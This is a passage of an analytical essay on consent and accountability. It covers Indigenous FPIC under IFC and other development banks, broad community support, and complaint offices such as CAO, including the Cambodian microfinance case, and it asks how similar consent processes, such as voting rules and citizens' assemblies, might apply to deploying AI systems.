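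Consent can also come from people who do not represent the community. When the Saramaka case returned to the Inter-American Court in 2008, the judges made clear that the Saramaka, not the state, decide who represents them. Lenders have been less careful about this. Africa Oil, an IFC client in Kenya, reported an agreement with the Turkana people. When Oxfam visited, it learned that the community had received two copies, but one holder was away and the other could not find his. Residents did not know what the agreement contained, and they blockaded the road less than four months after it was signed. According to the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development's guidance, *Environmental and Social Policy 7* (2025), the bank's rules now put more emphasis on evidence that representatives are legitimate and that the community deliberated. This should help, although a lender that examines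 a community's internal politics too closely may end up choosing its leaders.

A documented agreement can be invalid if people were pressured, deceived or paid to give it. In Colombia, IFC disclosed a plan to support the Elecnorte transmission line, which would affect 170 Indigenous communities and ten Afro-Colombian and traditional groups. The company reported that the communities had freely consented, and the interior ministry accepted the consultation. The communities then sued, alleging fraud, and Salcito reports that a court ruled in their favour and ordered a new consultation. Elsewhere in Colombia, officials have approved negotiations in which people received false or excessively technical information, and companies have offered leaders money. In India, people living near a planned cement works believed that the site would become a children's park.

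A company can pay a community without bribing it, and PS7 itself requires compensation and, in some cases, a share of the benefits. Whether a payment is a bribe seems to depend mostly on who receives the money and whether the community knows about it. An assembly that debates and accepts a $2 million offer for a community fund has made a bargain. If the company instead gives three leaders $20,000 each before the vote, it has bought their support. An offer of a clinic is harder to judge, because people with no other doctor may be unable to refuse it, even if everybody knows the terms.

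IFC accepted most of Salcito's recommendations, including that an expert on Indigenous rights help screen projects from the start. It agreed that it should be more open about its decisions but denied that it had missed cases where consent was necessary. Salcito also wanted specialists on staff, but IFC considered outside experts adequate. In Latin America, where governments often run their own consultations, IFC typically reviews the official process instead of requiring a separate one. This avoids duplication, but judging by Elecnorte, the review can miss a lot.

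### The 2026 proposal on community support

Most people affected by IFC's projects are not Indigenous, and for them the closest standard to consent is broad community support. IFC rarely finds it. Inclusive Development International's *Incorporation of a new Broad Community Support requirement* (2026) counted 172 Category A projects that IFC disclosed between January 2012 and October 2025. IFC found broad support in 31 of them and was still assessing it in 17. For the other 124, it stated without explanation that the test did not apply.

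Inclusive Development International, which represents communities in disputes over development projects, wants IFC to require borrowers to obtain community support for every high-risk project. The company would have to negotiate the project's design, ways to avoid harm and a package of benefits with the community, which would have independent lawyers and technical advisers. IFC would base its own finding of community support on the resulting agreement and would not pay out any money before the agreement was reached. The loan terms would require the company to keep its promises, and IFC would either enforce them or let the community do so. The group also asks IFC to consider extending the requirement to Category B projects.

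This would give non-Indigenous communities much of what PS7 gives Indigenous peoples, based on harm rather than self-determination. They would not have a full veto, because the group would still allow a government to expropriate their land over their objections in exceptional cases, after a strict human rights assessment. It would not allow a government to take Indigenous land without FPIC. It is also unclear how much support counts as broad, and a company could exploit that uncertainty, as it can with uncertainty about who is Indigenous.

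IFC first responded that Inclusive Development International had misunderstood the existing test, which binds IFC and not its clients, and that more transparency and guidance would meet the group's concerns. The group replied that it understood this and was asking IFC to change the test. In April 2026 IFC announced that it was developing a separate standard on stakeholder engagement, which could contain the new duty. IFC's *Sustainability Framework Update* (2026) lists stronger FPIC requirements among the requests from civil society but does not commit IFC to them.

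The group tells companies that conflict costs more than agreement. It cites a 2014 study by Rachel Davis and Daniel Franks, who found that delays could cost a major mining project up to $20 million a week. Half of the 50 mining conflicts they examined led to blockades, and more than a third led to at least one death. In a 2017 study of 200 Latin American infrastructure projects that had faced conflict, the Inter-American Development Bank found that 81 percent were delayed and that a lack of community benefits had contributed to the conflict in 84 percent.

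These figures show that conflict is expensive. They are weaker evidence that agreements prevent it, because both studies selected projects where conflict had already occurred. An agreement may still be worth its cost. If negotiating and honouring one costs a mine $15 million, and a ten-week blockade would cost $200 million, the agreement pays for itself if it reduces the chance of such a blockade by 7.5 percentage points.

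As with community benefit agreements, the argument is strongest for communities that can delay a project. For other communities, the proposal would depend on IFC withholding its money.

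## Who could consent to the deployment of an AI system

The Indigenous people who fish above the dam can agree or refuse because they had their own institutions long before the company arrived. Most people affected by AI have no such institutions to speak for them. Indigenous peoples are the main exception, and so far their claims have mostly been about the data, languages and knowledge that developers use to build models.

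### Indigenous claims over data and knowledge

The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, in *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), applied FPIC to information as well as land. It defines Indigenous data as anything about Indigenous peoples, anything that comes from them and anything that may affect them, including their languages, culture and genes. Under what it calls Indigenous data sovereignty, a people has a right to own this data and control its use. Like consent over land, this right is based on self-determination.

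In Advice No. 18, attached to the study, the Expert Mechanism addressed its recommendations to companies as well as states. It said that anyone who holds Indigenous data should respect the people's own rules about use, reuse and collective consent, including for generative AI. Reuse matters because developers often train models on material collected for another purpose. For example, a community that let a linguist record its elders in 1985 did not agree to the recordings being used to train a speech model. Where a people had no rules yet, the Expert Mechanism recommended the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics).

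The advice does not bind companies, so a people may need to protect its data by contract. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand, collected recordings in te reo Māori and built its own AI tools. An official of the International Telecommunication Union told a United Nations panel in July 2026 that Te Hiku had put the recordings under a licence that keeps control within the community and forbids using them for surveillance or discrimination. Te Hiku can enforce the licence against anyone who accepts it, but would have more trouble with a company that copied recordings from a website without accepting it.

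At the same panel, Maren Storslett of Norway's Sámi Parliament argued that FPIC should apply throughout the life of an AI system. Mexico's delegate wanted consent for developing and using AI. The European Union's *Panel discussion on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses weaker wording, supporting Indigenous Peoples' "meaningful participation" in the design and governance of AI systems "that affect them" while "respecting the principle" of FPIC. Like the UN Declaration's articles on laws and projects, this wording leaves room to argue that a government must seek consent but need not obtain it.

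The phrase "that affect them" is also broad. A general-purpose model affects Indigenous peoples much as it affects everyone else. If that were enough to require their consent, any one of the world's roughly 5,000 Indigenous cultures could block its release. It seems more reasonable to require a people's consent for the use of its own data and knowledge, and for systems aimed at its members or its land. The Expert Mechanism gives an example from India, where a programme to digitise land records dispossessed Adivasi communities because it did not recognise collective ownership. The traditional reasons for requiring FPIC would clearly apply to an AI system that did the same.

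Even when a people has a clear claim, it may be hard to say who can consent for them. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus' *Panel Discussion on rights of Indigenous Peoples and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that clicking a box is not enough for consent, and that decisions about shared knowledge belong to customary law and collective processes. But shared knowledge can't be divided between communities the way land can. Suppose four communities speak the same language, and three license their recordings to a developer while the fourth refuses. The developer can leave out the fourth community's recordings, but its model will still learn the language from the other three. Noelani Arista, a historian of Hawaiʻi who spoke at the panel, finds little agreement on what data sovereignty means, and asked whether Indigenous peoples "or anyone else on the planet" have a right to refuse.

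Some workers also have a body that can object on their behalf. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of its works council, which staff elect, before introducing technology that can monitor them. If the two cannot agree, a conciliation board decides, so the council can stop the employer from acting alone but cannot always block the system. The council represents only that employer's staff, not job applicants or customers.

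### Whether exposing people to risk requires their consent

Most people have no council or customary government that a developer could consult about AI. One could still argue that the developer needs their consent. A doctor who gives a patient an experimental drug without asking wrongs the patient, even if the drug turns out to be harmless. A developer that releases a dangerous model seems to wrong the public in a similar way.

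The argument assumes that if people have a right against a harm, they also have a right against the risk of it. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a risk could be and still violate the right. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Sven Ove Hansson answers that a right against every risk would be "socially untenable". Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the residents' chance of dying, and requiring every resident's consent would ban driving.

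Hansson concludes that a theory of rights cannot itself supply a probability below which risks can be ignored. As Nozick pointed out, people who believe in strict rights think that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. If no harm is too small to count, it is hard to explain why a probability should be.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, requiring everyone's actual consent would produce "a society of stalemates", because a few people could block any factory whose emissions reached them. Some philosophers appeal instead to hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under ideal conditions. *Risk Ethics* concludes that this makes risk no easier to judge, because the answer still depends on disputed values.

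According to a research project at Stockholm University, many scholars who have studied the question doubt that there are any rights against mere risk. On their view, a developer wrongs nobody until harm occurs. That is hard to accept for a disaster so large that nobody could compensate the victims. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder argues that an unlimited right against risk would drastically restrict everyone's freedom, but that an ethics based on rights cannot treat exposing others to risk as generally harmless.

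In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risks by others, but that this right can be overridden when the risk is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Driving more or less meets this condition, because most people endangered by traffic also benefit from the roads.

This test is stricter than comparing total benefits with total costs. Suppose a model gives a million people, including 1,000 translators, benefits worth $500 each, but also gives each translator a one in ten chance of losing $200,000 in future earnings. The total benefit is $500 million and the expected loss is $20 million, so the model passes a comparison of totals. But each translator is $19,500 worse off on average. Paying them that much would cost $19.5 million, or about 4 percent of the total benefit, and paying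 them more would leave them better off on average.

Hansson's test would let society accept some risks without asking everyone. It still requires someone to judge whether the system is fair and whether each person benefits, and the developer has an interest in the answer. The comparison with driving also depends on the size of the risk. *Risk Ethics* contrasts a one in a billion chance of running over a pedestrian, which most people would accept, with a one in ten chance, which they would not. Experts disagree widely about how likely frontier AI is to cause a catastrophe, so they are likely to disagree about which of these risks deployment more closely resembles.

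### When every group must agree

Asking groups instead of individuals would reduce the number of vetoes, but perhaps not by enough to make unanimous agreement likely. Suppose a developer needs the agreement of 50 groups, and each has a 95 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 agree is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. Even if each group had a 99 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all 50 agree would be about 61 percent.

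Real groups do not decide independently. They read the same news and may follow each other, which makes both unanimous agreement and widespread refusal more likely. Bargaining can make agreement less likely. Suppose a model would earn $100 million and cost each of 50 groups $1 million. The developer could pay each group $1.5 million and keep $25 million, leaving everyone better off. But each group knows it can stop the project. If each holds out for $2.5 million, the total would be $125 million, more than the model would earn, and the deal would fail.

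Requiring unanimous consent may be right even when unanimity is unlikely. If the model would ruin one group in 50, that group's refusal may be what consent is supposed to achieve. But a veto gives the same power to a group that wants a larger payment as to one that faces ruin.

If only 45 of the 50 groups have to agree, the chance of success rises from 8 percent to about 96 percent. But the five that refuse could be the ones with the most to lose. A good rule would therefore have to account for how many people object, how strongly they object, and whether they object to the same thing.

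### A formal model of collective consent

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies such rules mathematically. In its model, each voter ranks a set of options and marks the ones they find acceptable. A rule then produces the list of options the group consents to, which may contain every option or none. Someone else later chooses from the list, so each option on it has to be defensible on its own.

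Dong and colleagues give three reasons to leave an option off the list. Too few people may accept it, it may impose too much on a minority, or a clearly better option may be available. To address the first, they define sufficient support as at least a fixed share of voters finding the option acceptable. The right share could be 40 percent for some decisions and 90 percent for others. They prove that a fixed threshold is the only kind of rule that judges each option separately and meets some basic conditions, such as treating all voters alike and never penalising an option for gaining approval.

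A threshold does not account for how the objectors feel. To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues adapted an idea economist Hervé Moulin published in 1981. A group that makes up a fraction *s* of the voters can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and all prefer more than 1 − *s* of the full set of options to it. The larger the group, the smaller this share needs to be.

Suppose ten representatives consider five ways to handle a new model: keep it private, give it to hospitals, sell it to approved companies, offer it to the public through a monitored service, or publish its weights, the numbers needed to run it. Seven find publication acceptable. The other three do not, and all rank it last. With a threshold of one half, publication passes. Under the minority rule, the three objectors can block publication if they all prefer the same options to it and those options make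 up more than 70 percent of the total. They all prefer the other four options, or 80 percent, so they can block it. If they objected for different reasons and agreed on only two better options, they could not block it.

Under the minority rule, an option can pass even if hardly anyone approves of it, as long as the objectors disagree about what would be better. Dong and colleagues therefore prefer a variant, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, which compares the number of objectors with the number of people who approve of the option instead of with all voters. An option then needs the approval of at least half the voters, and a minority's power to block options grows faster as the minority approaches half the voters. Ten voters out of 100 can always block the 11 percent of options they like least (10/90), and 40 voters can block 67 percent (40/60).

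In the example, two objectors could now stop publication if the other eight approved of it. Their weight is 2/8, or 25 percent, so they must prefer more than 75 percent of the options to publication, and they prefer four of the five, or 80 percent. A lone hold-out could not stop it with five options on the list, but could with ten if they ranked publication last.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on which options are offered. If the developer offers only two, publishing the weights or keeping the model private, three objectors out of ten prefer only half the options to publication. That isn't enough to block it under either version of the minority rule, so publication passes. A developer could therefore remove a minority's veto by leaving out compromises, and objectors could gain a veto by adding more alternatives that they all prefer to publication.

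The condition about better options also seems too cautious. If everyone finds some option acceptable, the group cannot consent to any option that even one person rejects. Suppose all ten representatives would accept keeping the model private, but nine would much prefer to give it to hospitals and the tenth rejects that. Under this rule, the group could consent only to keeping the model private.

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets covering elections, kidney allocation, self-driving cars and AI models' responses to ethical questions, as well as on simulated votes. In 50 of the 319 cases about AI responses, a simple majority threshold accepted a response that a united minority could have blocked. In 52 of them, the first minority rule accepted a response that fewer than half the participants approved of. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core avoided both problems, as it is mathematically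 guaranteed to do. The tests show that these problems occur with real opinions, but not whether the losers would accept the result as fair. The model also assumes that people vote honestly, although someone could rank an option last just to help block it.

### Consent assemblies

Any rule that requires public consent needs voters, but eight billion people cannot study every model. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes assemblies of randomly selected people to decide how companies may use personal data. These assemblies would replace the cookie notices that most people click without reading.

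A regulator or company would submit a request explaining the planned use and its likely effects. The organisers would choose the members of an assembly by lottery, so that it resembled the population in age, gender, income and perhaps attitudes to privacy. The members would hear from the company and independent experts, and discuss the request. They could accept it, accept it with conditions or reject it, and only decisions with at least 75 percent support would count as recommendations.

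Kyi and colleagues imagine how this might work, though they have not tried it in practice. In their example, a start-up wants to buy photographs from online platforms to train an image generator. The users once agreed to "sharing data with third parties", but they could not have foreseen generative AI, and many of the photographs show people who never had an account. The platforms ask for an assembly of users and non-users, and the assembly refuses consent.

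Ordinary citizens' assemblies often reach agreement. In one study that Kyi and colleagues cite, three-quarters of proposals had the support of more than 90 percent of members. This suggests a 75 percent threshold is realistic, though members may agree more readily on proposals they developed together than on a company's request.

Small groups could still go unheard. If a group makes up 1 percent of the population, a purely random assembly of 100 people has a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of including none of its members. Organisers can reserve places for the group, but only if they know it has a particular stake. Kyi and colleagues also suggest separate assemblies for groups that AI systems have harmed.

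A good sample of the public may predict what everyone would decide if they had time to study the question, but that prediction is not their agreement. Even if 75 out of 100 similar patients said they would have an operation, a surgeon would still need consent from the next one. A jury can bind people who did not choose it only because the law gives it that power. A legislature could give an assembly similar power, and the assembly's authority would then come from the legislature.

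Kyi and colleagues mostly treat the assemblies as advisory. Regulators and companies could depart from a recommendation if they explained why. People who disagreed could also opt out and keep their data, which helps to justify letting an assembly decide on their behalf. That justification is weaker for deploying a model, because a person can refuse to use the model but cannot opt out of fraud that criminals commit with it or of a fall in the price of their work. For most harms of deployment, a random sample can therefore advise on what the public should accept but cannot consent on everyone's behalf.

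An assembly might be better suited to refusing than to giving consent. If it rejects a model, people lose possible benefits, but nobody has exposed them to a new danger without their agreement. But a refusal would have to last, and under the proposal a company can revise a rejected request and take it to a new assembly. If each assembly had a 20 percent chance of accepting, a company that asked five times would have a 67 percent chance of getting at least one yes. Regulators could prevent this by requiring a substantial change to the request or a long wait before the company asks again.

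A company could also hold an assembly and ignore it. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) argues that people affected by AI should help to govern it, and warns of "participation-washing", in which organisations invite people to take part but give them no real power. It uses the planner Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, which runs from manipulation through consultation to citizen control. A purely advisory consent assembly would be a thorough form of consultation, and calling its advice "consent" could imply that its members have more power than they do.

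### What "strong public buy-in" would require

In October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures demanded something like public consent for the most powerful AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is strong public buy-in. The statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026.

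As a consent standard, this resembles FPIC in some ways. Development could not go ahead until the public agreed, and the condition about scientific consensus would help inform that agreement. But the statement gives no rights to any particular people or minority, and it includes no method for measuring buy-in.

The institute published a poll of Americans with the statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64 percent of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and 5 percent supported the current lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. This does not follow, because the other 95 percent may include people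 who are undecided or who want a regulated race.

The poll is decent evidence that public buy-in was missing in the United States in 2025. A more favourable poll would be weaker evidence that the public had consented, because people answer polls in a few minutes, often about something they have not studied, and the wording can change the result. A general question about superintelligence also does not describe a particular system with known risks, as a consent process for a dam would describe the dam.

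A vote would come closer to consent if it concerned a specific proposal, followed a period of public debate, and could stop the project. The organisers would have to set the required majority beforehand, since a "strong" majority could mean 55 percent to a developer and 80 percent to a critic. They would also have to decide which countries' citizens could vote. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so an American referendum could hardly settle the matter for everyone else.

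### Consent to a model that keeps changing

Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) requires people to decide before the project begins, with accurate information about it. A company building a dam can describe the height of the wall and the area the reservoir will flood, and neither is likely to change much afterwards. An AI developer often changes a model after release, and may not know everything the model can do.

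*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reported that one OpenAI model scored 18 percent on a set of arithmetic problems. The same model, without retraining, scored 79 percent when the words "Let's think step by step" were added to the prompt. Anyone who had agreed to its release on the basis of the lower score would have been misinformed, even if the developer had disclosed everything it knew.

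Kyi and colleagues would call a new assembly, with new members, whenever the technology or the law changes. Taken literally, this would be unworkable, because a large citizens' assembly may meet for about 20 days, and a developer that updated its model every month would need one in session most of the time. Lenders have a more practical rule for dams. They require the borrower to get permission for major changes to the plan. A regulator could similarly require new consent when a model gains a specified dangerous ability, or when a deployer begins to use it for a new purpose such as welfare decisions. The people consulted would have to set these triggers at the start, because a developer would be tempted to call every change minor.

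Renewed consent also requires that someone can act on a refusal. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can withdraw an update, restrict an ability or shut the model down. If it publishes the weights, it can do none of these things to downloaded copies, and other people can change those copies. Gade and colleagues, in *BadLlama* (2023), removed the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200.

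Consent to an open release is consent to whatever anyone later makes of the model. People can still give it, since they can knowingly accept an uncertain and permanent risk, and flooding a valley for a dam is permanent too. But the risk justifies asking for stronger support than for a service that the developer can withdraw. It is also a reason to run the model as a service first, so that people know more about its abilities before they decide on a release that nobody can reverse.

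### Whether governments already consent for their citizens

A developer could reply that the public can already consent through the legislators it elects, who decide which risks to allow from cars, medicines and power stations. On this view, an extra consent process for AI would let a small group of activists or randomly chosen people overrule the voters' representatives.

This reply is fairly strong when a legislature has decided. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in 2024 by 523 votes to 46, after years of public argument, and the members who voted for it have to answer to their voters. The reply is weaker when a legislature has done nothing, because the lack of a law may mean that legislators approve, that they disagree or that they have not considered the matter. Elections also combine many issues, so a vote for a party because of its tax policy reveals little about the voter's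 opinion of AI.

Elected governments can also neglect minorities, which is one reason FPIC exists. The Expert Mechanism observes that some states still deny that Indigenous peoples exist within their borders. Such a state can hardly claim to consent on their behalf. At the July 2026 panel, an Indian member of parliament disputed his government's position that India has no distinct Indigenous peoples, and put their number at about 140 million.

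Still, for most risks to most citizens, a legislature has a better claim to decide than a company, a poll or a random sample, because it can make binding decisions and voters can replace its members. An assembly could help legislators by showing what people think once they have studied the question, and a rule like Dong and colleagues' could help them see when a majority is about to impose too much on a minority.

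But no legislature can consent for people in other countries. The US Congress may accept a risk for Americans, but Kenyans did not elect it. The World Bank has dealt with a version of this problem on shared rivers. Its policy on international waterways normally requires a government that wants a loan for a dam to notify the other countries along the river and give them time to object, usually up to six months. The Bank considers their objections and may ask independent experts for advice, but the other countries have no veto.

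A similar duty to notify other governments before a major release would be feasible and give them time to prepare. A duty to obtain their consent would bring back the hold-out problem. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations were independently 99 percent likely to agree, the chance of unanimous consent would be about 14 percent.

Governments could instead decide separately, each for its own territory. This is possible for a model that the developer runs as a service, as OpenAI showed when it made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy in 2023. But a government can refuse only the use of the model within its borders. Its citizens could still receive fraudulent messages written with the model in another country, or lose work to foreign competitors who use it. The government would need the cooperation of the developer's home country to refuse those risks as well.

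## Independent accountability mechanisms: procedure and record

People who never had the chance to refuse a project can still complain about it. Development banks have handled such complaints for more than 30 years through offices called independent accountability mechanisms. Some complaints have changed projects and helped people, but most have had no result, and none of these offices can order a bank to pay.

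### Why development banks have complaint offices

The World Bank created the Inspection Panel in 1993 after a long campaign against the Sardar Sarovar dam on India's Narmada river. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) describes the Panel as a concession that communities harmed by the Bank's projects won from the Bank. These communities had little prospect of suing, because governments that found an international organisation usually give it immunity from lawsuits so that one member's courts cannot interfere with their shared work. In TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026), two advocates for complainants argue that without complaint offices the banks would have no legitimate claim to this immunity.

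Fishermen and farmers from the Indian state of Gujarat tested IFC's immunity from suit in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*. They blamed a coal-fired power plant at Mundra, for which IFC had lent $450 million, for damage to their water, fisheries and crops. They first went to IFC's complaint office, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), which found in 2013 that IFC had fallen short of its own policies. IFC's management disputed much of the CAO's report. In 2015 the fishermen and farmers sued IFC in Washington.

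The lower courts held that IFC was absolutely immune. In 2019 the US Supreme Court disagreed, by seven to one. A 1945 US law gives international organisations the "same immunity" as foreign governments. The Court read this as the immunity governments have now, which does not cover lawsuits based on certain commercial activities connected to the United States.

The villagers still lost. A district court ruled in 2020 that the commercial exception did not apply because their case was essentially about the plant in India, not IFC's actions in the United States. An appeals court agreed in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time in 2022. Few people are likely to benefit from the 2019 judgment, since most harm from development projects happens outside the United States. In that judgment, the Court also observed that an organisation's founding charter can give it more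 protection than the 1945 law does.

Because development banks have legal immunity, most people who think a bank has failed them can turn only to its complaint office for an examination of what it did. Private AI developers don't have this immunity, so the case for an AI complaint office would have to rest on other grounds, such as the cost and delay of going to court.

### How a complaint proceeds

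Suppose the company that runs the dam releases too little water, and the fishing families downstream lose most of their catch. IFC is one of the lenders, so the families can write to CAO.

CAO first decides whether the complaint is eligible. It checks that IFC is financing the project, that the complaint concerns social or environmental effects, and that the project affects or could affect the people complaining. It does not yet consider whether the complaint is justified. Next, it asks the families and the company whether they would accept mediation. If both agree, a mediator helps them negotiate without anyone having to decide who was at fault, and CAO monitors any settlement.

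If either side refuses, the case passes to CAO's compliance staff, who appraise it before they investigate. LICADHO's *IFC Board to Review CAO’s Decision to Investigate Cambodian MFI Complaint* lists some of the criteria: preliminary signs of harm, preliminary signs that IFC may have broken its environmental and social policies, and a plausible link between the two. Since 2021, IFC's management has been able to ask the board, on specific technical grounds, to review a decision to investigate.

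The investigation tests whether IFC followed its own policies. The dam company's conduct matters mainly as evidence of whether IFC did so. If the company stopped reporting the river's flow and IFC never asked why, CAO could find that IFC failed to supervise the loan. If IFC's staff read every report, warned the company and did everything else the policies required, CAO would have to find that IFC complied, even though the families had lost their fish. CAO also has no authority to judge whether the policies are good enough, so a gap in them protects IFC from an adverse finding, however severe the harm.

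When CAO finds a violation, IFC's management is supposed to respond with an action plan. The board, whose members represent the governments that own IFC, decides whether to approve the plan, and CAO monitors what IFC does. CAO can recommend compensation but cannot order IFC or the company to pay it. If the board approves a plan that gives the families nothing, they cannot appeal to anyone.

The World Bank's Inspection Panel follows a broadly similar procedure for complaints about the Bank's loans to governments. At least two people must complain together, and the Panel needs the board's approval to investigate. In 2020, the Bank added a separate Dispute Resolution Service for mediation.

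### How often complaints lead to a result

By May 2026 the Inspection Panel had received 186 complaints, or fewer than six a year, about the World Bank, which finances many hundreds of projects at a time. Roughly a quarter led to a full investigation. Accountability Counsel, a non-profit that helps people bring complaints, keeps a database of complaints to the accountability offices of many development banks. By its count, fewer than a quarter have ended in a mediated agreement or published compliance findings, and neither outcome necessarily includes compensation.

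Such figures somewhat understate the offices' effectiveness, because some complaints are about matters they cannot consider, such as the award of a contract. If 40 of 100 complaints fall outside an office's remit and 15 produce a result, the office has produced a result in a quarter of the cases it could take. But the figures also omit people who are afraid to complain or have never heard of the office.

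Complaints also take a long time. A task force that advised the World Bank Group on merging its complaint offices reviewed nine cases, and six were still in monitoring or carrying out an action plan in March 2026 (*Draft Report for Public Consultation*, 2026). Two of those six dated from 2020. The task force mostly chose recent cases, so this is weak evidence about how long complaints usually take, but somebody who has lost a livelihood may not be able to wait even three years.

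In *Remedy in Development Finance* (2022), the UN human rights office studied why people harmed by projects so rarely obtain a remedy. Banks tend to treat remedy as the client's job, and the client may be unable or unwilling to pay. Action plans often correct the bank's procedures but do little for the people who complained. Banks also worry that contributing to a remedy could expose them to lawsuits or encourage more claims. Few projects set money aside for harm, so the parties start looking for it after the budget is spent. The UN office suggested arranging the money in advance, for example through insurance or a contingency fund. If the lenders to the $600 million dam required the company to reserve 1 percent of the cost, the fund would hold $6 million, or $1,500 for each of the valley's 4,000 people.

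In *World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability system*, the Bank Information Center describes the Group's failure to deliver remedy as persistent but thinks reform could help.

### Complaints that improved projects

Some of the best results have come from mediation. In 2008 former sugar workers in Nicaragua complained to CAO about an epidemic of chronic kidney disease, which they associated with their work for a company that IFC had financed. The two sides chose a team from Boston University to study the causes. During the research, the company provided food aid and supported housing and new sources of income. The workers therefore got help without first having to prove what had made them ill. An investigation of IFC's compliance could hardly have given them that. A similar approach might benefit people who cannot show which AI system harmed them, if a company is willing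 to negotiate.

In Mongolia, herders complained to CAO in 2012 and 2013 that the Oyu Tolgoi copper and gold mine was reducing their pasture and water. In 2017 the herders, the company and the local government signed agreements on compensation and access to pasture and water. The parties took more than four years to reach agreement, and the herders had outside legal support that many complainants lack.

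An investigation can also change how a bank treats later projects. Construction workers on a road that the World Bank was financing in Uganda sexually abused local girls. The Bank cancelled its funding in 2015 after the community complained to the Inspection Panel, whose report the next year described serious failures of supervision. The Bank then created a task force on gender-based violence, tightened its requirements for contractors and supported services for the survivors. People near other construction sites are probably safer as a result. But after cancelling the loan, the Bank could no longer use it to influence the contractor in Uganda.

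### Eighteen borrowers in Cambodia

In February 2022 two Cambodian human rights groups, LICADHO and Equitable Cambodia, complained to CAO on behalf of people who had borrowed from six lenders. IFC was exposed to these lenders through 13 investments, some direct and some through funds. The lenders offered microfinance, or small loans to people whom ordinary banks do not serve. According to CAO's *Compliance Investigation Report Regarding IFC’s Exposure to Financial Institutions in Cambodia* (2025), the average loan grew from $409 in 2006, about two-thirds of Cambodia's annual income per head, to $4,578 in 2023, nearly twice the income per head. Lenders relied heavily on borrowers' land as collateral.

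CAO examined the cases of 18 borrowers. Fifteen had sold farmland or other productive assets to repay their debts and earned less afterwards. Ten had taken children out of school, and in every case children had gone to work. Six had cut back on food. Seven belonged to an Indigenous community and had sold plots that overlapped with its communal land. All but one said that the lenders' staff had threatened them, for example with the police or the loss of their homes.

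These accounts come from the borrowers themselves, although CAO found that they fit a pattern documented by UN agencies and academics. The accounts do not show how common such harm is among the more than 400,000 small businesses that IFC's Cambodian clients have reached. CAO also acknowledged that microfinance had raised living standards for many poor households.

According to CAO's *Cambodia* case page, some parties were interested in mediation, but not all of them could agree to it. CAO decided to investigate in June 2023. IFC's management asked the board to review that decision, the first request of its kind, but withdrew the request a month later. CAO submitted its report in October 2025, more than three and a half years after the complaint. It found that IFC had violated its Sustainability Policy in both assessing and supervising the investments, and that these violations were related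 to the harm the 18 borrowers had suffered.

### Whether the rules covered lending

IFC's *Management Report in Relation to the CAO Compliance Investigation Report* (2026) accepted that the harms were serious but denied that IFC had broken any rule. Its main argument was that the Performance Standards and the Sustainability Policy cover what borrowers do with a loan, not how the lender makes the loan or collects it. On this reading, when a farmer borrows to grow cassava, IFC's rules would apply if the farming damaged a neighbour's land, but not if the lender pressed the farmer to sell the field.

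IFC based this on the policy's definition of social impacts, which refers to the "surrounding community and workers" and does not mention customers. IFC manages risks to customers separately, through Client Protection Principles that CAO does not oversee. It also pointed out that the Asian Development Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development had recently clarified that their environmental and social rules limit consumer protection to product safety, though it conceded that the European Investment Bank takes a broader view. In IFC's opinion, CAO was rewriting the policy and retroactively finding IFC in breach of the new version.

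CAO replied that the framework applies to all of a project's social risks unless IFC has specifically excluded them, and that nothing in it excludes borrowers. CAO relied on PS1's protections for vulnerable groups and, because many microfinance borrowers are poor, on IFC's commitment that development should not disproportionately burden poor and vulnerable people. IFC had also known about the danger for years, because a 2009 assessment funded by the World Bank had warned of it.

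On the text alone, the dispute is fairly close. IFC's definition of social impacts does seem to be written for neighbours and workers. But if the exclusion of customers had been obvious, other banks would have had less need to clarify it. IFC's position is weakest on communal land. When an Indigenous borrower sells a plot to an outsider, the whole community, including members who never borrowed and so are not customers, loses part of its territory. IFC forbids microfinance clients to finance activities that impinge on Indigenous land without the people's documented consent. IFC answered that this rule, too, concerns the business a loan pays for, and that borrowers often pledged land with their community's knowledge.

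CAO and IFC also disagreed about how well the separate system had protected borrowers. CAO found that IFC had put the Client Protection Principles into some contracts but had neither required clients to report on them nor monitored compliance. IFC said that it visited its clients every year and interviewed their managers and staff. Both accounts could be true, because such visits might reveal little about what credit officers say to borrowers at their homes.

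### The board's decision

The board sided with management on 23 June 2026. According to a statement IFC (2026) published the next day, the board recognised "no policy noncompliance" but approved a "Special Management Action Plan" for the 18 complainants. IFC would hire a local facilitator to help them seek easier loan terms, such as deferred repayments or lower interest. It would also support a financial ombudsman for Cambodia and better certification for about 65,000 credit officers. The board did not explain in the statement why it rejected CAO's reading of the policy.

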